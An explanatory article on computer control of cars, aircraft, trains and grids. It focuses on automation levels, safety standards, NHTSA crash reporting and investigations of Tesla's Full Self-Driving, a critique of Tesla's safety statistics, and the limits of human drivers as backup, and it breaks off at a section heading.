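# Computer control of cars, aircraft, trains and power grids: safety record and spread

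## What it means for a computer to control a safety-critical system

A safety-critical system is a machine or network whose failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage. Cars, aircraft, trains and electricity grids are all safety-critical, and computers now control parts of each. Software steers cars along motorways, limits what an airliner's pilot can command, stops trains that run past a signal and disconnects power stations from the grid in a fraction of a second. Some of this control is decades old and goes largely unnoticed, while newer uses such as driverless taxis are disputed. The safety of any such system depends on what the computer can measure, what it may do on its own, who takes over when it cannot continue, and how people find out that it has gone wrong.

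### The control loop

Engineers describe automatic control as a loop: sense, decide, act, then sense again. Anti-lock brakes are an everyday example. When a driver brakes hard on a wet road, the wheels can stop turning while the car keeps moving, and a car with locked front wheels does not steer. A sensor at each wheel therefore measures how fast the wheel turns, and a computer works out the slip, which is the fraction by which the wheel lags behind the car:

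slip = (speed of the car − speed of the wheel's rim) ÷ speed of the car

A freely rolling wheel has a slip of 0 and a locked wheel a slip of 1. Tyres on dry asphalt brake best at a slip of around 0.1 to 0.2. If the car travels at 20 metres per second and the rim of one wheel at 12, the slip is 0.4, and the computer opens a valve that lowers the brake pressure at that wheel. The wheel speeds up, the pressure returns, and the cycle repeats several times a second, which the driver feels as a pulsing pedal.

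Even in this simple loop, the computer usually doesn't measure the car's speed directly. It has to infer the speed from the wheels, which is hardest on ice, where all four can slow down together. Any control system acts on an estimate of the world, and that estimate can be wrong even when every part is working.

### Who is in charge

A computer can advise a person, as a collision warning does when it sounds an alarm and leaves the braking to the driver. It can act while a person supervises, as when a car steers itself and the driver has to keep watching the road. It can also act alone, as anti-lock brakes do because no driver could approve each opening of a valve. Anti-lock brakes act only for moments, though, and perform a very narrow task.

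The standard scale of automation for cars comes from SAE International, an engineers' association; railways have their own scale, the grades of automation. The SAE levels differ in who steers, who watches the road, and who provides the fallback, meaning whoever or whatever takes control, or brings the car to a safe stop, when the computer cannot continue. They also differ in operating conditions, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and hours the system is designed for. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and SAE International (2021), excludes brief interventions such as automatic emergency braking, in which the car brakes for an obstacle its sensors detect, because they do not change the driver's job. The standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) tabulates the roles roughly as follows:

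| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Person ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

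The important distinction for safety is between Level 2 and Level 4. A Level 2 driver-assistance system steers and controls speed while a human watches the road and stays responsible. A Level 4 automated driving system does all the driving within its operating conditions and needs no human ready to take over, so the car can travel without a driver in it, which is called driverless operation. Level 3 is an awkward middle case because the person may stop watching the road but must take over on request. US regulators use the term "automated driving system" for Levels 3, 4 and 5.

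ISO and SAE assign levels by the role that the designers gave the driver and the system, not by how well the car drives. A driver who has stopped looking at the road is still the driver, and a Level 2 system that has gone a thousand kilometres without a mistake is still a Level 2 system. The same car can also have more than one level, such as Level 2 on the motorway and Level 4 for parking itself.

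The difference between the levels shows when something goes wrong. If the camera behind a Level 1 automatic steering feature fails, the feature displays a message and switches off, and the driver has to steer from that instant. A Level 3 system that loses a radar prompts the person to take over, and slows down while it keeps driving for several more seconds. A Level 4 car with a serious fault might turn on its hazard lights, pull onto the shoulder, park and call for help. The ISO and SAE standards call the end state a "minimal risk condition", and also allow the car to reach it by stopping in its current lane.

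An automated car needs a fallback when it leaves its operating conditions, just as it does when a fault occurs. At Level 4 the system itself must respond when the car reaches the edge of its permitted area or the weather worsens, while at Level 2 the driver must. ISO classes it as misuse to switch on a motorway feature in a city, where the car may drive past a stop sign without stopping, even if the car cannot prevent the feature from being switched on.

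Cars and trains can usually stop when a fault occurs. An airliner cannot stop in flight, and shutting down a power grid causes a blackout, so designers of aircraft and grids need control to continue through a fault, by machine or by hand.

### Written rules, learned control and two kinds of failure

In anti-lock brakes, engineers wrote the rule for the middle step of the loop, which is to release the brake pressure when wheel slip exceeds a threshold. Another engineer can read that rule, check it against the physics and test it on either side of the threshold. This method doesn't work when situations vary too much to describe. For example, nobody can write a rule that uses pixel brightness to define what a pedestrian looks like from every angle and in every light.

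For such tasks engineers use learned control. They train a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that converts an input such as a camera image into an output such as "pedestrian" or "steer left". Training adjusts the numbers over many examples until the outputs are right often enough. The network may then handle scenes that no engineer foresaw. But it contains no written definition of a pedestrian, and its success on the examples is only statistical evidence that it will handle the next scene correctly. Many cars use a network to recognise objects and written rules to decide how hard to brake.

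This has changed what engineers have to count as failure. The car industry's older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a dead sensor, a chip that corrupts a number or a software bug. It assumes that the car would be safe if everything worked as specified. ISO 21448 covers cars that are dangerous even though nothing has broken, because the specification left something out or the system's abilities fall short of the situation. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. A mechanic would find no fault, and a replacement camera of the same type, feeding the same software, would very likely make the same mistake at the same sign. Written rules have this weakness too, since a specification may omit a rare road sign, but ISO singles out machine learning as an area where it matters.

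Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* relays lorry drivers' accounts of automatic brakes that came on for the shadow of an overpass or a guardrail on a bend. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, has been investigating certain Freightliner trucks since May 2023 and has 18 complaints of braking when there was no obstacle. Some of those trucks came to a complete stop in the traffic lane. Complaints are poor evidence of how often this happens, because drivers don't report correct stops, and NHTSA's administrator credits automatic braking in cars with preventing "countless crashes". Still, the agency has given large carmakers two more years, until September 2031, to meet a stricter braking rule for new cars, because it says the technology has not progressed as much as it expected.

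Developers can test for the triggers they have thought of. ISO 21448 has separate provisions for known and unknown dangerous scenarios, and the 2022 edition added a clause on monitoring the system once customers are using it. This is a sensible addition, because some of the evidence will only come from use on the road.

### Redundancy and its limits

The classic defence against parts that break is redundancy, which means duplicating sensors, computers or actuators so that one failure does not remove a function. For example, a Level 4 car that loses its main electrical supply can use a backup to reach a safe stop.

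The arithmetic looks very good at first. Suppose that at any given moment each of two sensors has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being out of order, and that the two fail independently. The chance that both are out is then

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000.

Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's failures are common-cause failures, meaning that something disables both sensors at once, such as a fault in a shared power cable, a bug in the software that both run, or ice across the whole front of the car. The probability that both sensors fail this way is 0.05 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 20,000. The other 95% of failures remain independent and add a little under 1 in a million. The total is about 51 in a million, roughly 50 times the first figure.

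A third sensor of the same kind hardly helps if shared causes disable it along with the other two. The chance of losing all three then stays near 1 in 20,000, compared with one in a billion if the sensors failed independently. Halving the share of failures that come from common causes nearly halves that chance. This is why engineers may put a radar beside a camera, or have separate teams write the same program, even when another copy would be cheaper.

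Those calculations concern broken parts. Duplication helps even less when a system works as designed but doesn't perform well enough, because two identical cameras running the same network will tend to make the same error, such as mistaking a sign for a lorry.

The human supervisor of a Level 2 system is also a redundant channel, but not a very independent one. ISO gives the example of a car that steers itself on the highway while a second camera checks that the driver is paying attention. For harm to occur, the car must take a wrong path, the driver must be inattentive, and the monitoring camera must fail to detect this in time. Multiplying these three small probabilities would understate the risk, because low sun can blind the road-facing camera and dazzle the driver at the same time, and a system that seldom errs gives its driver a reason to look away.

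### From crash report to recall

ISO and SAE standards are voluntary. In the United States, manufacturers certify before sale that their own vehicles meet federal rules, and NHTSA deals with defects mostly after sale. Its main tool is the recall, a formal declaration of a safety defect and its remedy. For software, the remedy is often an over-the-air update. US law counts defects in performance as well as in parts and materials, so a vehicle can be recalled even if nothing has broken.

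NHTSA needs crash reports to find defects. Its older reporting system collected claims of death and injury every quarter but did not show whether the vehicle had automation. In June 2021 NHTSA therefore issued a Standing General Order that requires companies to report crashes involving Level 2 systems and automated driving systems. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, applies to a crash on a public road if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. This includes crashes in which the system switched off, or the driver took the wheel, shortly before impact.

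A company must report such a crash within five days of learning of it if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day rule also applies if a vehicle was towed away. Companies must also file monthly reports of less serious crashes involving these systems if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle. Companies that fail to report risk penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

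The rules before June 2025 were stricter. Companies had one day to report the most serious crashes, and they had to report any Level 2 crash that ended with a tow truck and every crash of an automated driving system, however slight. In its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, NHTSA defends the change on practical grounds. The one-day rule kept company staff on call through weekends, the agency's own follow-up often began several days later, and most companies telephoned about a noteworthy crash anyway. These are reasonable arguments for allowing five days instead of one, but they do little to justify dropping the tow-away reports. The order no longer requires a report of a Level 2 crash that wrecks a car if no airbag inflates, nobody goes to hospital and no vulnerable road user is struck.

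Less was lost at Level 4, where many of the old reports described minor incidents. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed the reports on Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. They reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, including one in which a car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. They kept 736 of these as crashes on public roads with the system driving, and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22% of those crashes to the police. They acknowledge that this judgement is subjective, but most of the crashes would still count as minor if it were modestly wrong.

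These data have limits as a safety record. Totals from before and after June 2025 measure different things. Companies have sometimes reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and vice versa, and NHTSA is still working with them to correct these errors. No national rule requires companies to publish the miles they drive, which are needed to calculate a crash rate.

NHTSA uses the reports mainly to spot patterns. When its Office of Defects Investigation sees a pattern, it opens a preliminary evaluation, gathering material from the manufacturer and looking for similar crashes. If the concern remains, the office upgrades the case to an engineering analysis, a deeper study that can include its own tests. It may close the case at either stage. Otherwise, the manufacturer usually declares a recall itself. If it refuses, NHTSA can order one after giving the company a chance to respond,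 and may have to defend the order in court.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes an investigation that took seventeen months to move from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis. The agency opened the preliminary evaluation of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's camera-based driver-assistance system, on 17 October 2024 in response to four crash reports under the Standing General Order. The case covered about 2.4 million cars. The suspected defect is the kind that ISO 21448 addresses. Glare or something in the air, such as dust, degrades the camera images, and the software fails to detect this or warns the driver too late. NHTSA upgraded the case on 18 March 2026, by which time it had listed nine crashes, one of them fatal. Tesla had started work on an update to the warning software in June 2024, before the investigation opened. Tesla estimated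 that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes, but in March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had sent it out, or to which cars.

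## Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving: how the software drives and where it fails

Tesla offers two driver-assistance systems. Autopilot, the older and simpler one, holds the car in its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. Full Self-Driving (FSD) also changes lanes, turns at junctions, responds to traffic lights and follows a route to a destination. Both are Level 2 systems, and Tesla now sells FSD as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Most of the open safety questions concern FSD, because it attempts far more driving tasks.

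### From camera images to steering and braking

Older versions of FSD worked in stages. Neural networks turned images from cameras around the car into a description of the scene, such as a van 40 metres ahead moving at 15 metres per second, a lane line on the left and a red light. A planning program, much of which engineers had written by hand, then compared possible paths and discarded those that would hit something or break a rule. The last stage converted the chosen path into a steering angle and a level of acceleration or braking. Engineers could inspect what passed from one stage to the next. If a car ran a red light, they could check whether the network had labelled the light green or the planner had gone ahead despite a correct label.

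With version 12, which reached customers in early 2024, Tesla replaced the hand-written planning for city streets with learned control. A single "end-to-end" network now turns camera images into driving commands, and training on recorded driving adjusts all of it together. Engineers don't have to write a rule for how far to edge out past a double-parked van, and the network can use details that the old scene description left out, such as the way a pedestrian leans before stepping off the kerb. However, engineers can no longer check what one stage passes to the next, and the network contains no explicit rule against driving through a red light.

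Tesla began sending version 15 to a first group of US customers on 21 November 2026 and plans a general release in December. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the release notes. The main change is a new vision encoder, the part of the network that condenses camera images into numbers for the rest to use. Tesla trained it on millions of internet videos and uses the same encoder in its robotaxis and humanoid robot. A model trained on the routes that Tesla's fleet tends to take now also handles navigation at the start and end of a trip.

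Version 15 also changes the driver's display. Earlier versions drew the cars, lanes and signals that the software had detected. This gave drivers a crude check, because if a lorry on the road was missing from the screen, the software had missed it. The new display is a realistic video of the surroundings, generated by the same network that drives the car. It may make such omissions harder to notice, and Tesla has published no tests of this.

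The version a customer gets depends on the computer in the car. That computer has to run the entire network many times a second, so its speed and memory limit the network's size. The first installations that fleet trackers logged were all on Model Ys with Tesla's current computer, AI4. Cars with the previous one, Hardware 3, run a reduced version called "v14.3 Lite", and Tesla has not said whether they will get version 15. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, says that AI4 is enough for "superhuman driving" and that the next computer, AI5, will go into the robot instead of the cars. Full Self-Driving covers networks of different sizes and ages, so safety figures that pool them are harder to interpret.

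### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

Tesla stopped fitting radar behind its cars' front bumpers in May 2021 and dropped its short-range ultrasonic sensors in 2022, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026). An update also switched off the radar in cars that already had it. Tesla engineers reportedly warned Musk that rain or sun could blind the cameras, and he overruled them.

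Musk has given two arguments for relying on cameras. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the better-known one, that people drive with eyes and a biological neural network, so cameras and an artificial network should be able to do the same. The argument has some merit, because road builders design for human eyes, and radar cannot detect the colour of a traffic light or the text on a sign.

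Musk also argued that radar had become a source of error. An ordinary car radar measures distance and speed well but direction poorly, so a bridge over the road and a lorry stopped beneath it can return similar echoes. When the radar and camera readings conflict, the software has to choose between them, and a wrong choice makes the car brake for nothing or fail to brake. As the cameras improved, he said, the radar added more noise than information. In private messages that Electrek published, he conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed. Electrek, which is often critical of Tesla, replies that high-resolution radar is now widely available.

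The argument for adding radar is that it works in conditions where cameras see poorly. Radio waves pass through fog and dust, and low sun does not dazzle a radar. Lidar times the reflections of its own laser pulses, so it works in the dark and measures distance directly, without needing a neural network to infer it. Jalopnik claims that glare, fog and dust have little effect on either sensor. That is fair for radar but overstated for lidar, because fog droplets and dust also scatter laser light.

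The comparison with human eyes is weaker than it sounds, because people also crash in fog and glare. Low sun can blind several cameras at once, which is a textbook common-cause failure. Musk's point about noise applies mainly in ordinary conditions, when the cameras work well, and much less when they give almost no signal. Radar would not guarantee a correct response then, because the software would still have to tell the stopped lorry from the bridge. But a strong radar echo from something missing from the camera images would be useful evidence that the cameras have stopped working properly.

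### The reduced-visibility investigation

Without radar, Tesla's cars needed to recognise when their cameras were failing. In mid-2021 Tesla developed a degradation detection system and sent it to new and existing cars as an update. The system is meant to detect when the images are too poor to drive by and warn the driver early enough to take over. In its reduced-visibility investigation, NHTSA is examining whether the system does this.

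A rough calculation shows how early the warning has to come. Suppose that a car is travelling at 30 metres per second, about 67 miles per hour, towards a stationary vehicle hidden by glare. The driver needs 2 seconds to look, understand and press the brake, and the car covers 60 metres in that time. Braking at 7 metres per second squared then takes

30² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 64 metres.

The warning must therefore come at least 124 metres before the obstacle, which is just over 4 seconds away at the original speed. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, any alert came just before impact.

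The task is difficult because a washed-out image of an empty road can look like a washed-out image of a road with a lorry on it. A detector of this kind typically calculates a score and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. If engineers set the threshold low, the car warns or slows down in harmless haze and drivers learn to ignore the warnings, but if they set it high, the car fails to warn when it should. In its 24-item letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla for its counts of both kinds of error and whether changes that reduced needless braking made the system miss more real hazards.

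In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime. In its letter, NHTSA also asks what testing supported these changes. A driver watching the road, as Tesla instructs, is more likely to notice a sound than a yellow message on a screen. The agency excludes ordinary rain and darkness from the case because wipers and headlights can deal with them.

The fatal crash among the nine in the case happened on 28 November 2023, when a Tesla with FSD on struck a pedestrian. Tesla reported it under the Standing General Order seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began work on an update to the detection system the next day. The order's deadline runs from when a company learns of a crash, and NHTSA's summary doesn't include the date Tesla learned of this one. The agency is separately investigating delays in Tesla's crash reporting.

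By Tesla's own estimate, the update may have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them, and would have made no difference to the other six. When NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026, it questioned both the original detection system and the updated version. It also added six more incidents and extended the case to newer model years, which raised the number of cars to 3,203,754. Tesla's answers had also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in each of which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

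Tesla says it has since eliminated the effect of glare on its cameras with a capability it described on an April 2025 earnings call as "direct photon-counting". The phrase seems to mean that the network uses the camera chip's raw readings instead of a picture processed for human eyes. Raw readings can preserve contrast that processing discards, so the method may well help with glare, but it cannot restore light blocked by dust or detail lost where the sun has saturated the chip. NHTSA has asked which cars have the capability, when they got it and how Tesla tested it.

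The count of nine is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had kept it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD on, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. The case raises the concern that the car often fails to warn its driver when the cameras can no longer see well enough. It does not prove that FSD is worse than a human driver in fog and glare, because nine crashes among 3.2 million cars is a small number, human drivers also have many crashes in these conditions, and even a complete count would not give a crash rate.

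In its July letter, NHTSA also tries to establish what Tesla knew. Tesla submitted an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us" during the earlier phase of the case, and the agency now wants the emails, test records and meeting notes behind it. Electrek thinks the document almost certainly contains Tesla's analysis that radar catches hazards cameras miss. The title alone is weak evidence for that, but NHTSA, which has the document, considers it relevant to "Tesla's understanding of the limitations imposed by a vision-only" system.

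In another request, the agency quotes fifteen public statements by Tesla and Musk and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. The statements include "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" and Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". These two are relevant to a case about warnings because a driver who believes them has less reason to take over when visibility is poor.

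Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of the 24 answers to 23 September, including those on "Radar Saves Us" and photon counting. By late November 2026 NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor the end of the case.

### Red lights and opposing lanes

FSD also makes errors that bad visibility cannot explain. On 7 October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into cars that broke traffic law with the system on. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers 2,882,566 cars and lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people and killed nobody. In most of the reports, the car drove into an intersection against a red light or moved into a lane for oncoming traffic. In others, it went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a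 lane marked for going straight.

Six crash reports under the Standing General Order describe a Tesla that entered an intersection on red and collided with other vehicles, and four of those crashes caused injuries. In some of the incidents, the car appears to have stopped completely at the light and then moved off while it was still red. This failure is hard to supervise because a driver whose car has just stopped correctly has good reason to think it has detected the light. If the car then accelerates at a gentle 2 metres per second squared, it travels 9 metres in three seconds, which may be enough to reach crossing traffic.

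Tesla has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers the car cannot drive itself (Ott, 2026, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*). NHTSA accepts that the driver is responsible but asks whether sudden actions by FSD leave the driver enough time to supervise. If drivers do not have enough time, repeated instructions to stay attentive are a poor safeguard.

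Several of the incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, so the agency thinks the problem may be repeatable. If a network misreads a confusing signal, every car with the same software may make the same mistake there, whereas a human driver's misreading affects only one car. Engineers call this kind of shared fault a common-cause failure. A fix can spread through the fleet as quickly, and Tesla has since taken action to address the problem in Joppa. If it only corrected its map of the intersection, the network would be as likely as before to fail at similar signals elsewhere, whereas retraining the network might help both there and in Joppa.

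NHTSA followed up on this point in a letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). The agency asked Tesla whether the car's perception of the signals conflicted with its map data in each crash. It also asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, and for Tesla's assessment of whether an attentive driver could have intervened. By then the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports under the order and 4 media reports. Complaints had risen from 44 in October, two months earlier, and news coverage of the investigation may have prompted some of the new ones. Ott instead compares the 62 complaints with October's total of 58 incidents, which included other kinds of reports.

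Tesla's answers were first due on 19 January 2026, and NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 February. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) then gave Tesla until 9 March to supply the detailed incident records, including vehicle logs and video. NHTSA has not since announced that it has upgraded or closed the case, so it apparently remains a preliminary evaluation more than a year after it began. In October 2026 the agency also began considering a petition, described in NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones.

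### Is FSD nine times safer than a human driver?

Tesla responds to individual crashes by comparing averages. Its safety report for North America, published in October 2026, covers twelve months of driving. The last column of this table converts the report's figures into collision rates.

| Driving | Miles per major collision | Major collisions per 10 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD on | 6,006,200 | 1.7 |
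| Tesla driven manually with active safety features | 2,031,221 | 4.9 |
| Average US driver | 660,164 | 15.1 |

The comparison that Tesla advertises is

6,006,200 ÷ 660,164 ≈ 9.1,

and its launch video for version 15 accordingly calls FSD "9x safer than a human". But a Tesla driven manually already goes 2,031,221 ÷ 660,164 ≈ 3.1 times as far between major collisions as the average driver. FSD cannot take the credit for that part. The comparison with manually driven Teslas is

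6,006,200 ÷ 2,031,221 ≈ 3.0.

A threefold improvement would still be impressive if the software had caused it. The trouble is that drivers choose when to switch FSD on. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Assume that FSD has no effect on safety whatever, and that Teslas have 1 major collision per million miles on city streets and 0.2 per million on motorways, whether or not FSD is on. Manual driving is 70% city and 30% motorway, while driving with FSD is 20% city and 80% motorway. The overall rates per million miles are then

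manual: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76

FSD: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36.

FSD looks 2.1 times as safe although it has prevented no crashes. If the people who use FSD most are also careful drivers, who crash 20% less often than other Tesla owners with or without it, the FSD rate falls to 0.29 and FSD looks 2.6 times as safe. The comparison could also use the whole national fleet, which is older than the manually driven Teslas and less likely to have automatic braking. If that fleet crashes 1.5 times as often as those Teslas on the same roads, its rate is 1.14 and FSD looks about 4 times as safe.

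The real effects may be smaller or larger than these. Separate figures for each type of road would remove the first effect, and a comparison with other new cars would remove much of the last. Driver selection is harder to remove, because the same person may switch FSD off for roadworks or heavy rain, so that the riskiest miles are counted as manual driving. Tesla could keep drivers' choices from distorting the result by choosing cars at random for the free trials it already offers, then comparing all crashes in those cars, with FSD on or off, with all crashes in the cars not chosen.

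In a letter that Senator Markey's office (2026) released in June, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal say that Tesla counted its own crashes by whether an airbag inflated but used a national figure for crashes in which a vehicle was towed away. They draw on a Reuters investigation and the work of the safety researcher Philip Koopman. Many tow-away crashes are too mild to inflate an airbag. If half of them were too mild, for example, the comparable national figure would be about 1.3 million miles per collision, and the ratio would fall from 9.1 to about 4.5. The letter predates the October report, so this criticism applies to the new figures only if Tesla has kept the same method.

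The senators also object that Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on within the last five seconds before impact, a rule that the October report keeps. The Standing General Order uses 30 seconds, and NHTSA's July letter on reduced visibility uses 15. The right window isn't obvious, because 30 seconds will include some crashes that had nothing to do with FSD, and five will miss crashes in which the driver took over from a bad position and struggled for longer. Tesla presumably counts a crash outside its window as manual driving, which would lower the crash rate for FSD and raise the one for manual driving. The simplest remedy would be for Tesla to publish the result for all three windows.

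Missing data may matter more. Tesla learns of crashes through the car's mobile connection, and it acknowledges in its report that poor coverage or damaged equipment can prevent this. The most violent crashes are the most likely to destroy the transmitter. Crashes of manually driven Teslas could go missing in the same way, but this would make Teslas look safer than they are, whether driven by software or by a person, when compared with the national average, which is based on crashes that police record.

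No outsider has audited the figures. They are consistent with FSD making attentive drivers safer, and a threefold gap between two groups of Teslas is large enough that it may not be entirely an artefact. But they can't establish that it does, and they certainly don't support the claim that the software is nine times safer than a person. A human supervisor could correct the software's mistakes on every FSD mile, whereas Waymo's driverless taxis have nobody at the wheel.

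### The 25-fold claim

The version 15 release notes, as reproduced by Teslarati, give a still larger figure, crediting the new encoder with "improving the critical intervention rate by 25x". Tesla's announcement changed this to "25x better handling of safety critical cases", and one of its self-driving engineers wrote that version 15 was "25x safer than v14 across the fleet". These are three different claims. An intervention is a moment when the driver takes over, and in most cases the car would not have crashed if the driver hadn't.

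Tesla has not disclosed how it defines a critical intervention, what baseline it used for the 25-fold change, or how many miles and interventions it counted. Version 15 had only just reached its first customers when the claim appeared, so the evidence must have come mostly from Tesla's own testing. A driver who trusts the car more or pays less attention will also intervene less often, even if the software has not changed.

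The claimed 25-fold reduction in interventions is not plausible as a reduction in crashes. Version 14 arrived in October 2025, so it did much of the driving behind Tesla's figure of 6 million miles per major collision. If version 15 had 25 times fewer major collisions, it would go about 150 million miles between them, or about 227 times as far as the average driver. Tesla's launch video claims only nine times as far. To support a rate that low with 95% confidence, Tesla would need roughly 450 million miles without a major collision, because n collision-free miles give an upper limit of about 3 ÷ n collisions per mile. The improvement in interventions may be real and even large, but nobody outside Tesla can currently check it.

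### What redacted crash records hide

The federal crash reports are of limited use to outsiders who want to test such claims about Tesla, because the company asks NHTSA to keep many details secret as confidential business information. According to the letter from Senator Markey's office, Tesla is the only reporting company that does this regularly. NHTSA receives the full reports, so its investigators can still see a pattern, but researchers, journalists and other road users can't use the redacted versions to check whether the agency has missed one.

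Records of some recent fatal crashes do not specify whether Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (FSD) was on. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports that a Model 3 with driver assistance on ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed an 82-year-old. The record confirms that "Full Self-Driving/Autopilot" was on but does not specify which. The difference is basic to understanding the crash, because FSD is designed to stop at stop signs and basic Autopilot is not. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, describes the same problem in the case of a car that crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed a man. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe three further cases from the redacted federal records.

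A system can be on during a crash without having caused it. The driver may have pressed the accelerator, or another vehicle may have left no room to stop. A narrative of the last few seconds could clear the software as easily as implicate it, so redacting every narrative does little to help Tesla if its safety claims are sound. Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026), citing NHTSA data, reports that Tesla also withheld the narratives of all four crashes in September 2026 involving Cybercabs, its new two-seat taxis, with a supervising driver on board. One of those cars hit another vehicle at 53 miles per hour on a motorway in Philadelphia.

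The investigation files are not much more informative. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the reduced-visibility case, nearly all either completely redacted or containing Tesla's requests for redaction. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since internal test reports could help competitors. But a competitor would probably gain little from learning which of the two systems was on, which software version the car ran, or how many seconds before impact it warned the driver.

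Until such details come out, the public often has only the driver's account. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through cones and flares into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and struck a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. When Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the crash, investigators had not confirmed that FSD was on at impact.

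## Human drivers as the backup for driver-assistance systems

A Level 2 system relies on its driver to catch its mistakes, so its safety depends on how well people do that job. Psychologists had reasons to doubt that people would do it well long before cars could steer themselves. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about operators of industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) argued that engineers automate a process because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. The operator ends up watching a machine that nearly always works and has to take over when it fails.

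Bainbridge gave several reasons why people are bad at monitoring an automated system and taking over from it. Manual skill fades without practice, especially the sense of timing. Even a highly motivated person can keep watching for only about half an hour when very little happens. An operator who has not been controlling the process also lacks a feel for its current state, which is why manual operators would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. Operators also usually take over when something is already wrong, which demands more skill than ordinary operation. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most operator training.

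Most car owners still drive by hand part of the time, so they are unlikely to forget how to steer. But they have almost the same trouble as pilots paying attention while automation is in control. They are also less well trained, since pilots rehearse failures in simulators and car buyers get only an owner's manual.

Driver inattention can cancel out much or all of the safety gained from better software. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a system makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its driver, who has learned to expect errors, misses one in 1,000. The car crashes once every million miles. Engineers then make the software a hundred times better, so that it errs every 100,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and misses one error in 20. The car now crashes once every 2 million miles, so it is only twice as safe. If the driver misses one error in five, the car crashes every 500,000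 miles, twice as often as before the improvement. Better automation makes driving safer only if the share of errors the driver misses grows by a smaller factor than the error rate falls.

### How far a car travels while the driver looks away

At 70 miles per hour a car covers 31.3 metres every second. A two-second glance at a screen, the longest that NHTSA's design guidelines recommend, therefore takes

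2 × 31.3 ≈ 63 metres.

Takeover time is the interval between the moment a driver needs to act and the moment he or she has effective control. If it lasts five seconds, the car travels

5 × 31.3 ≈ 156 metres

before the driver does anything useful, and braking at 7 metres per second squared adds another 70. A stopped lorry would have to be about 226 metres away when the takeover began.

An attentive driver needs much less than five seconds to respond, because they already know where the other cars are. Someone looking up from a phone has to find the hazard, understand it and choose between braking and steering. Bainbridge thought that failures which develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build a process if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Many motorway emergencies develop that fast, but Level 2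 systems leave them to the driver, on the assumption that the driver has been watching all along.

### Tempe, 2018

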